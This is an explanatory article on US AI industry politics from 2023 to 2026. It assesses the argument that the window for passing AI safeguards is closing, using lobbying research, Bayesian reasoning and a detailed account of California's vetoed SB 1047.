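# AI industry politics in the United States, 2023 to 2026, and whether the window for safeguards is closing

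## What is the closing-window argument?

The closing-window argument is a claim about political timing. Those who make it hold that legislators must enact safeguards on artificial intelligence (AI) soon, because the people and companies that gain power from AI will later be able to block them. A safeguard, in this sense, is a binding rule whose purpose is to keep AI developers, or the AI systems themselves, answerable to people and public institutions. The argument took its present shape in 2025, in the writing of researchers who study the long-run risks of AI. By then American politicians, companies and campaign groups were already fighting over such rules, and above all over rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. (Statutes usually pick these companies out by the computing power they use in training.)

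The closing-window argument is that as AI improves, supporters of safeguards lose leverage, the ability to pass safeguards into law and keep them in force, while opponents gain blocking power, the ability to stop, weaken, delay or undo them. On this view, a legislature that waits for better evidence may no longer be able to act on it.

### The steps of the argument

1. AI raises the wealth of those who control it, and their usefulness to governments.
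2. Wealth and usefulness become political power.
3. The people who hold this power will oppose rules that bind them.
4. Institutions come to depend less on ordinary people.
5. A safeguard that can pass now may therefore be impossible to pass later.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contains most of the steps in this argument, though it covers more than legislation. It describes how humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, because firms and governments keep finding machines cheaper and better than people.

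The argument begins with the economy. Labour has received around 60% of US GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Proponents say markets serve people fairly well because markets need them as workers and customers. If AI does the work instead, the income goes by default to whoever owns the AI. A little of this is already visible. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* gives the example of Duolingo, a language-learning company whose teams must show that AI cannot do a job before they hire a person for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that just five companies control the models on which most AI products run. But the premise is still mostly a forecast. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, notes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that no company yet earns even 1% of world GDP.

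AI companies can gain power from being useful to the state as well as from their wealth. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to rely on AI for defence and economic planning because rival governments will. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, point to early signs in Washington. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI as general as human intelligence. On the first full day of his second term, President Donald Trump joined the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. A government that depends on a few companies for growth and military strength has a reason to be lenient with them, whether or not they lobby.

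The step from money to politics is the most familiar one. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate it with the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its profits to influence law and public attitudes. They also describe a feedback loop in which companies that profit from replacing workers have reason to spend some of the profit on influencing policy and public opinion, and friendlier policy then brings them more profit. This could work even if elections continued. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar sketched a country in which voters grow richer and reward the candidate who offers the best handouts, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment out of public view.

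Kulveit and colleagues write that AI companies have an incentive to resist "some forms" of regulation for the sake of future profits. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* is harsher. Its main example is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision within fifteen months. The reversal suggests that companies oppose rules that would bind them, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can sincerely want one kind of rule and think another badly drafted. The industry argues that a patchwork of state rules would slow a useful technology, burden small firms more than large ones and help China, and a person can believe all of that without wanting to escape regulation altogether. The closing-window argument works as long as companies resist the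 rules that would constrain them most.

The premise about institutions is the least familiar, and the one that sets AI apart from oil or banking. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep a state serving their interests. People influence it explicitly through votes and public pressure, and implicitly because it needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and so must keep them productive and reasonably content. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and AI systems staff the army and the bureaucracy, the implicit influence disappears, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the explicit influence would last long without it.

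Drago and Laine base their essay on a comparison with rentier states, countries whose governments live on resource income instead of on taxing their citizens' work. They write that the resource curse is taking hold when AI companies supply a share of government revenue like the share oil supplies in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% in the average rich country. Their evidence for the curse is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have had similar resource income per head and long-lived autocracies, but between 1971 and 2010 child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, which had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil, shared the proceeds widely. Drago and Laine also cite a cross-country study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most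 states became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already strongly democratic did not. Norway is thus the best historical case for acting early, and it also shows that the incentives created by resource income do not determine the outcome.

The closing-window argument justifies hurrying only if an enacted safeguard is harder to repeal than a proposed one is to block. Otherwise, opponents strong enough to block a new safeguard could also repeal an old one. Hadshar warns that people in authority might simply remove protections that have become inconvenient. Drago and Laine concede that institutional solutions alone "won't be stable", and Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. In the United States, repeal is usually harder than blocking, because it has to pass through the same legislature and executive as enactment did. State laws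 are less secure, because a single act of Congress can displace them.

### What the writers say about timing

The most explicit statement about timing comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which Forethought published in March 2025. The paper mainly argues against the idea that people can leave most problems for a future superintelligent AI to solve, partly because some opportunities will expire first. Norms that governments set now may last, as the last major agreement on outer space has, nearly unchanged, for almost sixty years. Institutions take years to build. And some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power in a world after superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

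The same reasoning applies inside a country. Almost every American today might agree that no tiny group should be able to take over the government. As it becomes clear who stands to gain that kind of power, those people will work to keep it, and "it will be too late for those restrictions". Those restrictions are barriers to a seizure of power, which are very different from a rule about publishing safety plans. Applying the argument to ordinary regulation assumes that companies can already guess which rules will cost them money, and in that case part of the veil has lifted.

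Drago and Laine, for example, want lawmakers to ban AI systems from owning assets, holding shares or sitting on company boards now, before the systems are good enough for companies to want to give them those roles. The ban would be easy to pass while nobody has an interest in fighting it. *Position* (2026) applies the same idea to public revenue. It proposes a tax on the tokens (fragments of text) that AI models process, and argues that governments should pass it before they lose all incentive to look after people who no longer fund them.

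*The Closing Window* (2026) has a similar title but describes a different mechanism. Governments could lose the practical means to restrain AI because chips spread beyond their reach, developers learn to train models across many scattered sites, and AI research becomes automated. A legislature could then still pass a law but would be unable to enforce it. This is a serious possibility, but it has little to do with lobbying and elections, and evidence that the window is closing in one sense is not evidence that it is closing in the other.

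### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge put forward an earlier form of the idea in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that society can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if people know about the harm and can still change the technology. These two conditions rarely hold at the same time. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). Once the need is plain, change has become slow and costly.

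Collingridge's wording leaves open why change becomes hard. One reason is economic. People build their work and habits around a technology, and changing them is expensive for everyone. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later law-review article, adds a political reason, which is that groups with an interest in the technology's survival gather around it and obstruct control. The closing-window argument is a stronger version of this political reason, since AI is supposed to enrich such groups faster than earlier technologies did and also weaken everyone else's bargaining position.

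People who cite Collingridge in support of the closing-window argument tend to leave out the first half of his dilemma, which is that a legislature that acts early may regulate the wrong thing out of ignorance. His answer was to favour corrigible decisions, ones that a society can find to be wrong and then correct without too much expense or disruption. Genus and Stirling take up the theme of accountability in their critical review of his work, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge's advice supports early laws that force companies to disclose information and are easy to amend. It gives much less support to a detailed technical standard that legislators rush through because they fear they will get no second chance.

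### The opposing view: leverage grows with time

On the rival view, waiting often helps. Early in a technology's life, its harms are hypothetical, few voters care, and legislators hardly know what to write. Later there are victims and court cases. Parents, workers and professional bodies organise around their own grievances, and officials have spent years learning how the industry operates. Public attention to the issue (its salience) rises, so siding with the industry may hurt a politician who could have done so safely a year earlier.

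Tobacco, the example Kulveit and colleagues use, fits this view about as well as theirs. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to regulate tobacco products in 2009, forty-five years later. An optimist can point out that a very rich industry could not hold off the evidence for good, while a pessimist can point to the long delay.

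Wealth can also help the supporters of safeguards. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* collects evidence suggesting that societies invest more in safety as incomes rise, because people with more to lose will pay more to avoid disaster. If AI makes the public richer before it becomes very dangerous, voters should grow more cautious, though this does not follow if AI enriches only its owners. Powerful people also have competing interests. Hadshar observes for 80,000 Hours that preventing extreme concentration of power is in the interest of nearly everyone, including most people who are powerful now, since they might lose out to their rivals.

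*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal framework in which AI agents would own property and bear liability through corporations. It answers the fear of human disempowerment by saying that humans will retain "the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". This is an assertion as it stands, but American pensioners are some evidence for it, because they earn little from work and politicians of both parties still court them for their high turnout. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that pensioners vote in a state that still depends on human workers and officials, and that elections can continue while the decisions come to be made elsewhere.

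Drago and Laine themselves expect that a "warning shot", a catastrophe short of extinction, would make possible policies that are politically infeasible today. They predict no policy change after a small malfunction, but dramatic change after a large attack or a large autonomous failure, provided that AI's part in it is clear. They dread the result because they think frightened governments would centralise control over AI. Even so, their prediction implies that one window for political leverage would open late and suddenly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls, voters and officials also gain time to catch up.

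Defenders of the closing-window argument have considered the simplest form of this objection, that people would notice and coordinate. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures spill over from one part of society to another, so the institutions people would use to resist are also changing. Hadshar allows that society may well adapt and defend itself, but fears that AI will move too fast for it. The remaining disagreement is largely about speed. Harm attracts publicity, which leads people to organise, while profit buys influence, which brings more profit. Both processes are already under way. The theory doesn't settle which is faster, and the answer may differ from one kind of rule to another, since parents notice what a chatbot tells their child more readily than anyone notices a slow change in where the government gets its money.

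### Three claims that writers run together

The phrase "the window is closing" can mean any of three things:

1. Leverage is falling now.
2. Leverage will fall once AI is more capable.
3. Leverage will fall beyond recovery.

A reader can accept any one of these and doubt the others. Kulveit and colleagues rely on the later fall and its permanence. They think companies already have reason to resist regulation, but they also write that it is currently possible to intervene, and their main mechanism takes effect only once AI has displaced a great deal of human work. Their argument is therefore compatible with a run of victories for safeguards in 2025. A run of defeats would be little evidence about AI, since it could result from ordinary lobbying of the kind that banks and oil companies do.

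On one view, the window has long been shut because there was never much leverage to lose. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that democracies fail to restrain economic power because leaving it alone is part of how they work, and calls it "simply delusional" to expect them to restrain AI companies.

Leverage could also rise for some years before falling. Public alarm might grow through the late 2020s, and the economic position of ordinary people might collapse only after that. The closing-window writers would then be right that leverage eventually falls but wrong to advise passing whatever can pass today, since the best time to legislate would be near the peak. However, nobody can recognise a peak until it is over. This is an example of what Forethought calls the "evidence dilemma", in which the evidence becomes certain only when it is too late to prepare.

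The argument's strongest claim, that the window would close permanently, has the narrowest support. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the present concentration of AI infrastructure as "nearly impossible to reverse once established". *The Closing Window* is more careful and separates cases in which restraint becomes impossible from those in which it only becomes more difficult. Lobbying alone leads only to the second kind. Industries have captured governments before, and voters have taken some of those governments back. Kulveit and colleagues explain this by pointing out that even the worst regimes needed people to run them and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic needs. So the claim that AI would make the loss permanent rests almost entirely on the premise that institutions will stop depending on people, which has not happened yet in the United States.

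American politics from 2023 to 2026 is therefore mainly evidence about whether leverage is falling now. It offers some hints about the later fall, if one knows what evidence to look for, but very little about power that comes from AI itself rather than from AI companies' money.

### The American institutions involved

Congress passes laws for the whole country, and each state can pass its own laws for companies that do business there. Many leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, and all of them want customers there, so a California law can change what they do everywhere. The governor of a state can sign or veto a bill that its legislature has passed. Legislators can override a veto, in California by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but they very rarely do. Several of the state laws that matter here are transparency laws, which require developers to publish safety plans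 and report serious incidents but don't set a safety standard they must meet.

When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law wins. Congress can also displace state law on a whole subject, which lawyers call preemption. Floor preemption removes only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Broader forms remove stricter laws too, and Congress need not replace any of the laws it removes. In this fight, American politicians have used "moratorium" to mean a ban on states enforcing their own AI laws for a fixed number of years.

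An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it just as quickly. An order cannot repeal a state law, but the president can use one to direct government lawyers to challenge the law in court or agencies to use federal grants as pressure.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs mostly buy advertising. In the closing-window argument, they are the most direct way to turn AI wealth into the power to block safeguards, although supporters of safeguards have set them up too.

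### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman tells a Senate subcommittee that regulation of AI is essential.
- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order that makes developers of the most powerful models report safety-test results to the government.
- 7 February 2024: State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
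- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day back in office.
- 22 May 2025: The House of Representatives passes a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium.
- August 2025: AI investors and executives launch Leading the Future, a super PAC network with more than $100 million in commitments.
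- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an executive order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, another transparency law.
- During 2026: Washington turns toward federal oversight of AI, but Congress passes no law to establish it.
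- 3 November 2026: Americans vote in midterm elections after heavy spending by AI super PACs.

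## What evidence would show the window closing, and what would show it open?

Recent American politics can test whether supporters of safeguards are losing leverage now. A single defeat can't settle this, because safeguards may always have been hard to pass in the United States, in which case the window is narrow but not closing. A better test is whether supporters could get more or less in 2026 than in 2024, after the companies opposing them had grown richer. The window counts as open if their leverage is holding steady or rising.

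### Five measures

| Measure | If the window is closing | If the window is open |
|---|---|---|
| Resources: the money, staff, members and government allies on each side | The industry pulls further ahead of its opponents | Opponents raise more as the industry does, or gain allies who make up for the gap |
| Direct contests: who wins when the two sides want opposite things | The industry wins a growing share, including fights in which it has to change the law | The industry goes on losing some fights it badly wants to win |
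| Strength: what an enacted safeguard obliges companies to do, and the penalty if they don't | New laws get weaker, or only repeat what companies already do | New laws match earlier ones or go further |
| Durability: whether a safeguard stays in force, and officials enforce it | Congress, the president or the courts soon remove it | It survives attacks, and legislators add to it |
| Concessions: what supporters give up to get a safeguard passed | Each new safeguard costs more | The price holds steady or falls |

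Resources are the easiest of these kinds of evidence to count but the least useful alone, because both views expect AI companies to spend more on politics as they earn more. The views differ on whether any other group's resources will keep pace.

Concessions are the hardest evidence to judge. A sponsor who deletes an unworkable clause improves the bill, and the companies that asked for the deletion may have been right. A change counts as a concession only if it removes a duty the bill's supporters wanted to keep, or if they accept something they dislike in exchange, such as preemption of other state laws.

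Any verdict on how well state AI laws last is provisional while the fight over federal preemption continues. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (29 November 2026).

The measures also need to be read together, because a high success rate can be a bad sign. *Interest Group Influence on Policy Proposals and Passage* (Bos 2025) uses a formal model to show how. A legislator proposes a policy on a line from −1, which opponents like best, to 1, which supporters like best. Each group's loss is the square of the distance between the final policy and the one it likes best. Both groups then put effort into the fight over the bill. The group that puts in more effort wins, and neither gets its effort back.

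Suppose existing law sits at 0 on a policy scale and effort is equally burdensome for both groups. Passing a cautious bill, at 0.2, is worth 0.36 to supporters, and blocking it is worth 0.44 to opponents. The bill has about a 41% chance of passing. For a bold bill, at 0.8, the stakes rise to 0.96 for supporters and 2.24 for opponents, and the chance of passage falls to about 21%. The chance falls because a bolder bill raises the stakes more for opponents than for supporters.

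Legislators who expect strong opposition ask for less, and the interest groups allied with them often sponsor no bill at all, since they would have to pay for the fight. The bills these groups do sponsor pass at a high rate because the groups choose fights they can win. A string of mild AI bills could therefore pass easily even while the window was closing. The number of laws passed is weak evidence unless we also know what the laws require and what their sponsors wanted to write.

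### Why blocking is easier than passing

Counting wins and losses also requires a baseline, since most attempts to change federal policy fail, whatever their subject. The best source for one is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), which found that 60% of lobbying campaigns changed nothing and that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

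The book is valuable here because of its sample. Studies of lobbying tend to pick famous fights, but Baumgartner and colleagues drew organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, with the most active ones most likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the federal issue they had dealt with most recently. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, some famous (normal trade relations with China) and some obscure (what Medicaid pays clinical social workers in nursing facilities). The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They sorted 2,221 advocates into 214 "sides", each a set of people who wanted the same outcome. About 40% of the advocates were government officials. The researchers followed every issue for about four years.

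Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. The changes that did occur were usually large, with significant change on 27 of the 40 issues where policy changed and modest change on the other 13.

Some of the reasons come from how Congress works. A bill has to win the attention of busy people and then get through committees, both chambers and the president, while its opponents need to stop it only once. Opponents also have less to agree on. Defenders of existing policy almost always formed a single side, but on 22 issues the advocates of change worked against each other.

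Money mattered less than most people would guess. The side with more of any given resource won between 45% and 56% of the time, which is about chance. Rich sides tended to attract rich opponents, and coalitions often mixed rich members with poor ones. In a dispute over generic AIDS drugs for Africa, the drug companies had more resources than the activists and health groups opposing them. But President Bill Clinton sided with the activists and granted by executive order what Congress had dropped from a trade bill.

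Money does show an effect when each side's resources are compared with its opponents'. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated how a side's chances change when it moves from the 20th percentile of relative resources to the 80th. The probability of success after two years rose from 0.76 to 0.94 for defenders of existing policy and from 0.17 to 0.32 for challengers. After four years, the effect was weaker for defenders and had almost vanished for challengers. A resource advantage therefore helps, but defending existing policy helps much more, since defenders with few resources did far better than challengers with many.

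The very lopsided fights point the same way, though there were only 19. Defenders with a large advantage won six of seven, and challengers with a large advantage won five of twelve.

All of this concerns Washington, but much of the fight over AI has taken place in state capitals. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) studied Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where organisations must report which bills they lobby on and which side they take. Lobbying predicted what happened to bills, especially when it opposed them. It seemed to work by affecting which bills reached the agenda, rather than by winning over members of the committees that handled them. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, a literature review on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts 70% confidence on the claim that a dollar spent against a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent for one.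 The review also warns that evidence in this field is considerably worse than in other social sciences.

Wealth still matters. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) compares the finding with work by the political scientist Martin Gilens, which found that the positions of a small top tier of interest groups did influence whether policies were adopted. The two results are compatible if total spending on each side cancels out while a few entrenched groups keep their influence. An analysis in Good Authority adds that business can pursue its aims across many issues at once, while citizens' groups have to save their resources for the biggest disputes. Business can therefore lose the disputes that make the news and still prevail overall.

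Baumgartner and colleagues explain their own weak correlations similarly, arguing that existing policy already includes the advantages of the wealthy. For years American students took government-guaranteed loans from private banks, which earned fees while taxpayers carried the risk. The banks had already won that arrangement, so in each new Congress they only had to keep it.

AI differs from the older disputes in the sample. Few laws were aimed at frontier developers in 2023 because the technology was new, not because developers had won a long series of lobbying fights. Developers that wanted to be left alone therefore only had to block new laws. Because the technology was new, the balance of political forces had also not yet settled, so money might count for more in AI policy than it did in the older disputes.

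### Who had to change the law

Interpreting any episode therefore starts with identifying which side needed something new to happen. With SB 1047, the supporters of safeguards did. California had no such law, so they needed a majority in both chambers and the governor's signature. They won both majorities, but the governor vetoed the bill. Contested new bills often fail at the first attempt even when the window is wide open, so the veto by itself is weak evidence that the window is closing.

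The roles were reversed in the moratorium fight, where the industry and its allies needed Congress to take away states' freedom to pass and enforce AI laws for ten years. The Senate refused by 99 votes to 1. This was a real defeat for the industry, but supporters of safeguards had the advantage of defending the status quo. The vote showed that state safeguards could be defended, but it didn't show that new ones could be passed.

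If the industry persuaded Congress to override state AI laws without replacing them, that would be strong evidence that the window is closing. A demanding new safeguard that passed despite united opposition from frontier developers would be strong evidence that it is open.

Once a governor signs a safeguard into law, its supporters are defending the status quo and the companies have to change it. *Lobbying and Policy Change* has figures suggesting that repeal is usually hard, so someone who fears a richer opponent in five years has good reason to want the law passed before then.

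How much protection this gives depends on who made the rule. One of the 98 issues was a dispute over mining waste. In 1997 the Interior Department's chief lawyer ruled that a mining claim could have only one site for processing ore. The industry tried to get Congress to overturn the ruling and won only an exemption for one large mine. After George W. Bush became president, his appointees rescinded the ruling. President Biden's order on AI testing was also rescinded under a new president, and it would be odd to count the removal of such safeguards as proof that the AI industry's money had gained influence.

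The president's position also changes the odds in Congress. Baumgartner and colleagues found that existing policy had a 0.88 probability of surviving two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and 0.29 when it was. The second figure is based on only twelve issues, all federal, so it is only a rough guide. But the White House has been trying to displace state AI laws since December 2025. If those laws survive several years of that pressure, it will be more impressive than existing law surviving ordinary opposition.

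Some episodes can be evidence both ways. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft federal framework for AI that would preempt state laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill's supporters all want to change current law, whether for the federal rules or for the preemption. If Congress never passes it, supporters of safeguards will have kept the state laws but failed to get federal ones, which should be scored separately as a success on durability and a failure on new enactment.

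### How much one event should count

A little arithmetic helps in deciding how far a given event should move anyone's opinion. All the probabilities in what follows are illustrative.

Suppose someone thinks the window is equally likely to be closing or open. Suppose also that some event, perhaps the passage of a strong new safeguard over industry opposition, has a 20% chance of happening if the window is closing and a 50% chance if it is open. Among 100 countries, 50 with a closing window and 50 with an open one, the event would happen in 10 of the first group and 25 of the second. Of those 35 countries, 10 have a closing window, so seeing the event should lower the person's probability that the window is closing from 50% to about 29%. If the event doesn't happen, the probability should rise to about 62%, because 40 of the other 65 countries have a closing window.

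The strength of the evidence an event provides depends on how much more likely the event is if the window is closing than if it is open, or the reverse. Even a dramatic event is weak evidence if it was about equally likely either way. Suppose record political spending by AI companies had a probability of 0.95 if the window is closing and 0.9 if it is open. Someone who had put the chance that the window is closing at 29% would then raise it to about 30%. People can learn a great deal from a super PAC's budget about what the industry wants, but almost nothing about whether the industry is getting harder to resist. News that the money had beaten politicians who would otherwise have won would be much stronger evidence that the window is closing.

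It also matters which side was trying to change the law. Even well-resourced challengers in the 98-issue sample had only a 0.32 chance of getting change within two years, so the industry is fairly likely to fail to pass a moratorium whether the window is closing or open. If the probability of failure is 0.6 when the window is closing and 0.75 when it is open, a failure lowers the probability that it is closing from 50% to about 44%, a much smaller drop than the one to 29%. A crushing defeat should count for more than a narrow one, because a growing industry should at least be able to keep the vote close.

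Several events can together change an estimate a lot, but only if they are independent. Two independent events like the one in the first example would lower even odds to about 14%. If the second is a near copy of the first, signed by the same governor under the same pressures, the first had already made it likely, so the estimate should stay close to the 29% reached after the first.

People may also be tempted to choose the probabilities after they know the result. Those who believe the window is closing can say after every industry defeat that the companies had not really started trying, and those who doubt it can blame every industry victory on bad drafting. Either explanation may be true, but it should have affected the probabilities before the result came in. The figures on ordinary lobbying are useful partly because they date from long before anyone had a stake in this dispute.

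### Limits of the test

The most obvious limit is that the cases are few and linked. The same companies, senators and campaign groups appear in most of them, and each side learned from earlier fights. All the cases come from the United States, where a bill can be blocked at an unusual number of points. A legislature with fewer such points might both pass and repeal safeguards more easily.

A safeguard that has failed so far may also just need more time. SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024, less than three years before the 2026 midterm elections. Of the 98 issues sampled in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, ten had seen no change after two years but significant change after four, and lobbying on 62 continued for at least six years.

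Party control also changed during the period. When an administration defended existing policy, the estimated chance of change within two years fell from 0.24 to 0.06. The move from Biden to Trump in January 2025 could therefore have changed what was possible in Washington even if the industry had no more money than before. An outside shock, such as a frightening accident, might also produce a strict law in a month and give supporters of safeguards more leverage for a while, even if the longer trend was against them. It's hard to separate a trend from events of this size with so few observations.

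Worst of all, some of the evidence is invisible. Sponsors who expect to lose may never introduce a bill, or may weaken it before anyone sees a draft. Other bills are introduced and then die quietly, and Butler and Miller found that lobbying predicts which ones reach the agenda. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness* summarises the political scientist David Lowery's point that studies of influence concentrate on large controversies, where public opinion constrains politicians most and lobbyists should do worst. The well-known AI fights are controversies of this sort, so a record made up of them will tend to understate the industry's influence and make the window look more open than it is. Comparing first drafts with final laws and asking legislators what they decided not to propose can reduce this bias, though few legislators will admit they were scared off.

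## Why was California's SB 1047 vetoed?

The early drafts of SB 1047, its final text and the governor's stated reasons for vetoing it are all public, so readers can see both what opponents changed and what they stopped. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill to prevent disasters caused by AI models more powerful than any known at the time. It drew national attention because California's rules on privacy and carbon emissions have often shaped policy elsewhere, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted.

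### What the final bill required

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A start-up that trained its own model for $5 million would have had no obligations under these rules.

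The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Developers of covered models had duties at several stages:

- Before training, they had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan and publish it with sensitive parts removed.
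- Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. If an unreasonable risk remained, they could not release it.
- Every year from 2026, they had to hire an outside auditor to check their compliance.
- Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident, they had to report it to the state attorney general.

SB 1047 went well beyond transparency because it would have banned developers from releasing dangerous models. It would also have stopped them from silencing or punishing employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who took safety concerns to the state.

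SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue developers that broke its rules and seek damages and court orders. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, those penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's detailed rules.

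### How the bill changed on its way to the governor

The state Senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. The next changes made it stricter. In an analysis, the California State Assembly's privacy committee proposed removing an exemption for models whose developers could vouch that the models lacked dangerous capabilities, and adding outside audits from 2028. Under the final text, the audits would have started in 2026.

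In August, Wiener weakened the bill in response to criticism from the industry. He removed the threat of perjury charges for false statements to the state, dropped a planned enforcement division in the state's technology department, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". KQED reported that he also removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, though the final text still allowed penalties for an imminent risk to public safety. Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, had objected to the shutdown rule, which in the final text covered only copies that the developer controlled.

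The bill lost its enforcement division and much of the power to sue early. These were real concessions, but the audits and the duty of care survived. The definition of disaster had also hardly changed; the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version already used the $500 million figure. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry, told KQED that the bill had been "watered down" and was mainly symbolic, which seems too harsh.

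Anthropic, a frontier developer, was the company most closely involved in the August changes. It had pressed for a weaker bill over the summer. After Wiener adopted many of its suggestions, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic wasn't certain. Supporters counted this as an endorsement, but *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described the letter as neither supporting nor opposing the bill.

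The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the changes by 30 to 9 the next day. The concessions had made the bill milder on balance, but the number of senators voting no had grown from one to nine.

### Supporters and opponents

The bill split the technology industry. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom in a letter to sign it. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California, a progressive nonprofit. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI.

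The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran the most public campaign against the bill. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would discourage investment, create arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry and weaken America's lead in technology. OpenAI wanted the federal government to make the rules instead. Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that developers cannot reasonably be expected to control everything users do with their products (Roll Call, 2024).

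That argument had some force even against the amended text. Developers owed a duty of care even for copies that other people had modified, unless the changes were large enough to make those people developers themselves. A company that published its model could therefore be held responsible for changes made by strangers. Meta, which publishes its Llama models, had reason to worry, and so did academics who relied on free models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, opposed the bill. Supporters replied that a developer who cannot prevent dangerous modifications should think harder before publishing.

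Some of these opponents also had money at stake. An opinion article in The Guardian noted that Li had founded a billion-dollar start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and that three of the House Democrats had together taken more than $4 million from the industry over their careers. After the veto, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told Fortune (2024) that as a venture capitalist he was clearly biased. But the companies objected to some parts of the bill more than others. Local News Matters (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little against the whistleblower protections, even in their long letters to lawmakers.

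### What the lobbying records show

State filings show that technology companies spent heavily in 2024, but not how much they spent on SB 1047. Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 from January through June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). That sum also covered dozens of other policies.

Google then reported spending $10.7 million from July through September, nearly 90 times what it spent in the same months of 2023. CalMatters (2024) traced $9.75 million of this to two organisations that advertised against bills to make technology platforms pay for news. That left less than $1 million for everything else, including SB 1047, and Google had lobbied on more than 30 bills. Meta spent nearly $366,000 in the same quarter. Wiener said Google's lobbying on SB 1047 in the Capitol was "not a tidal wave"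 and that the company had been more active online.

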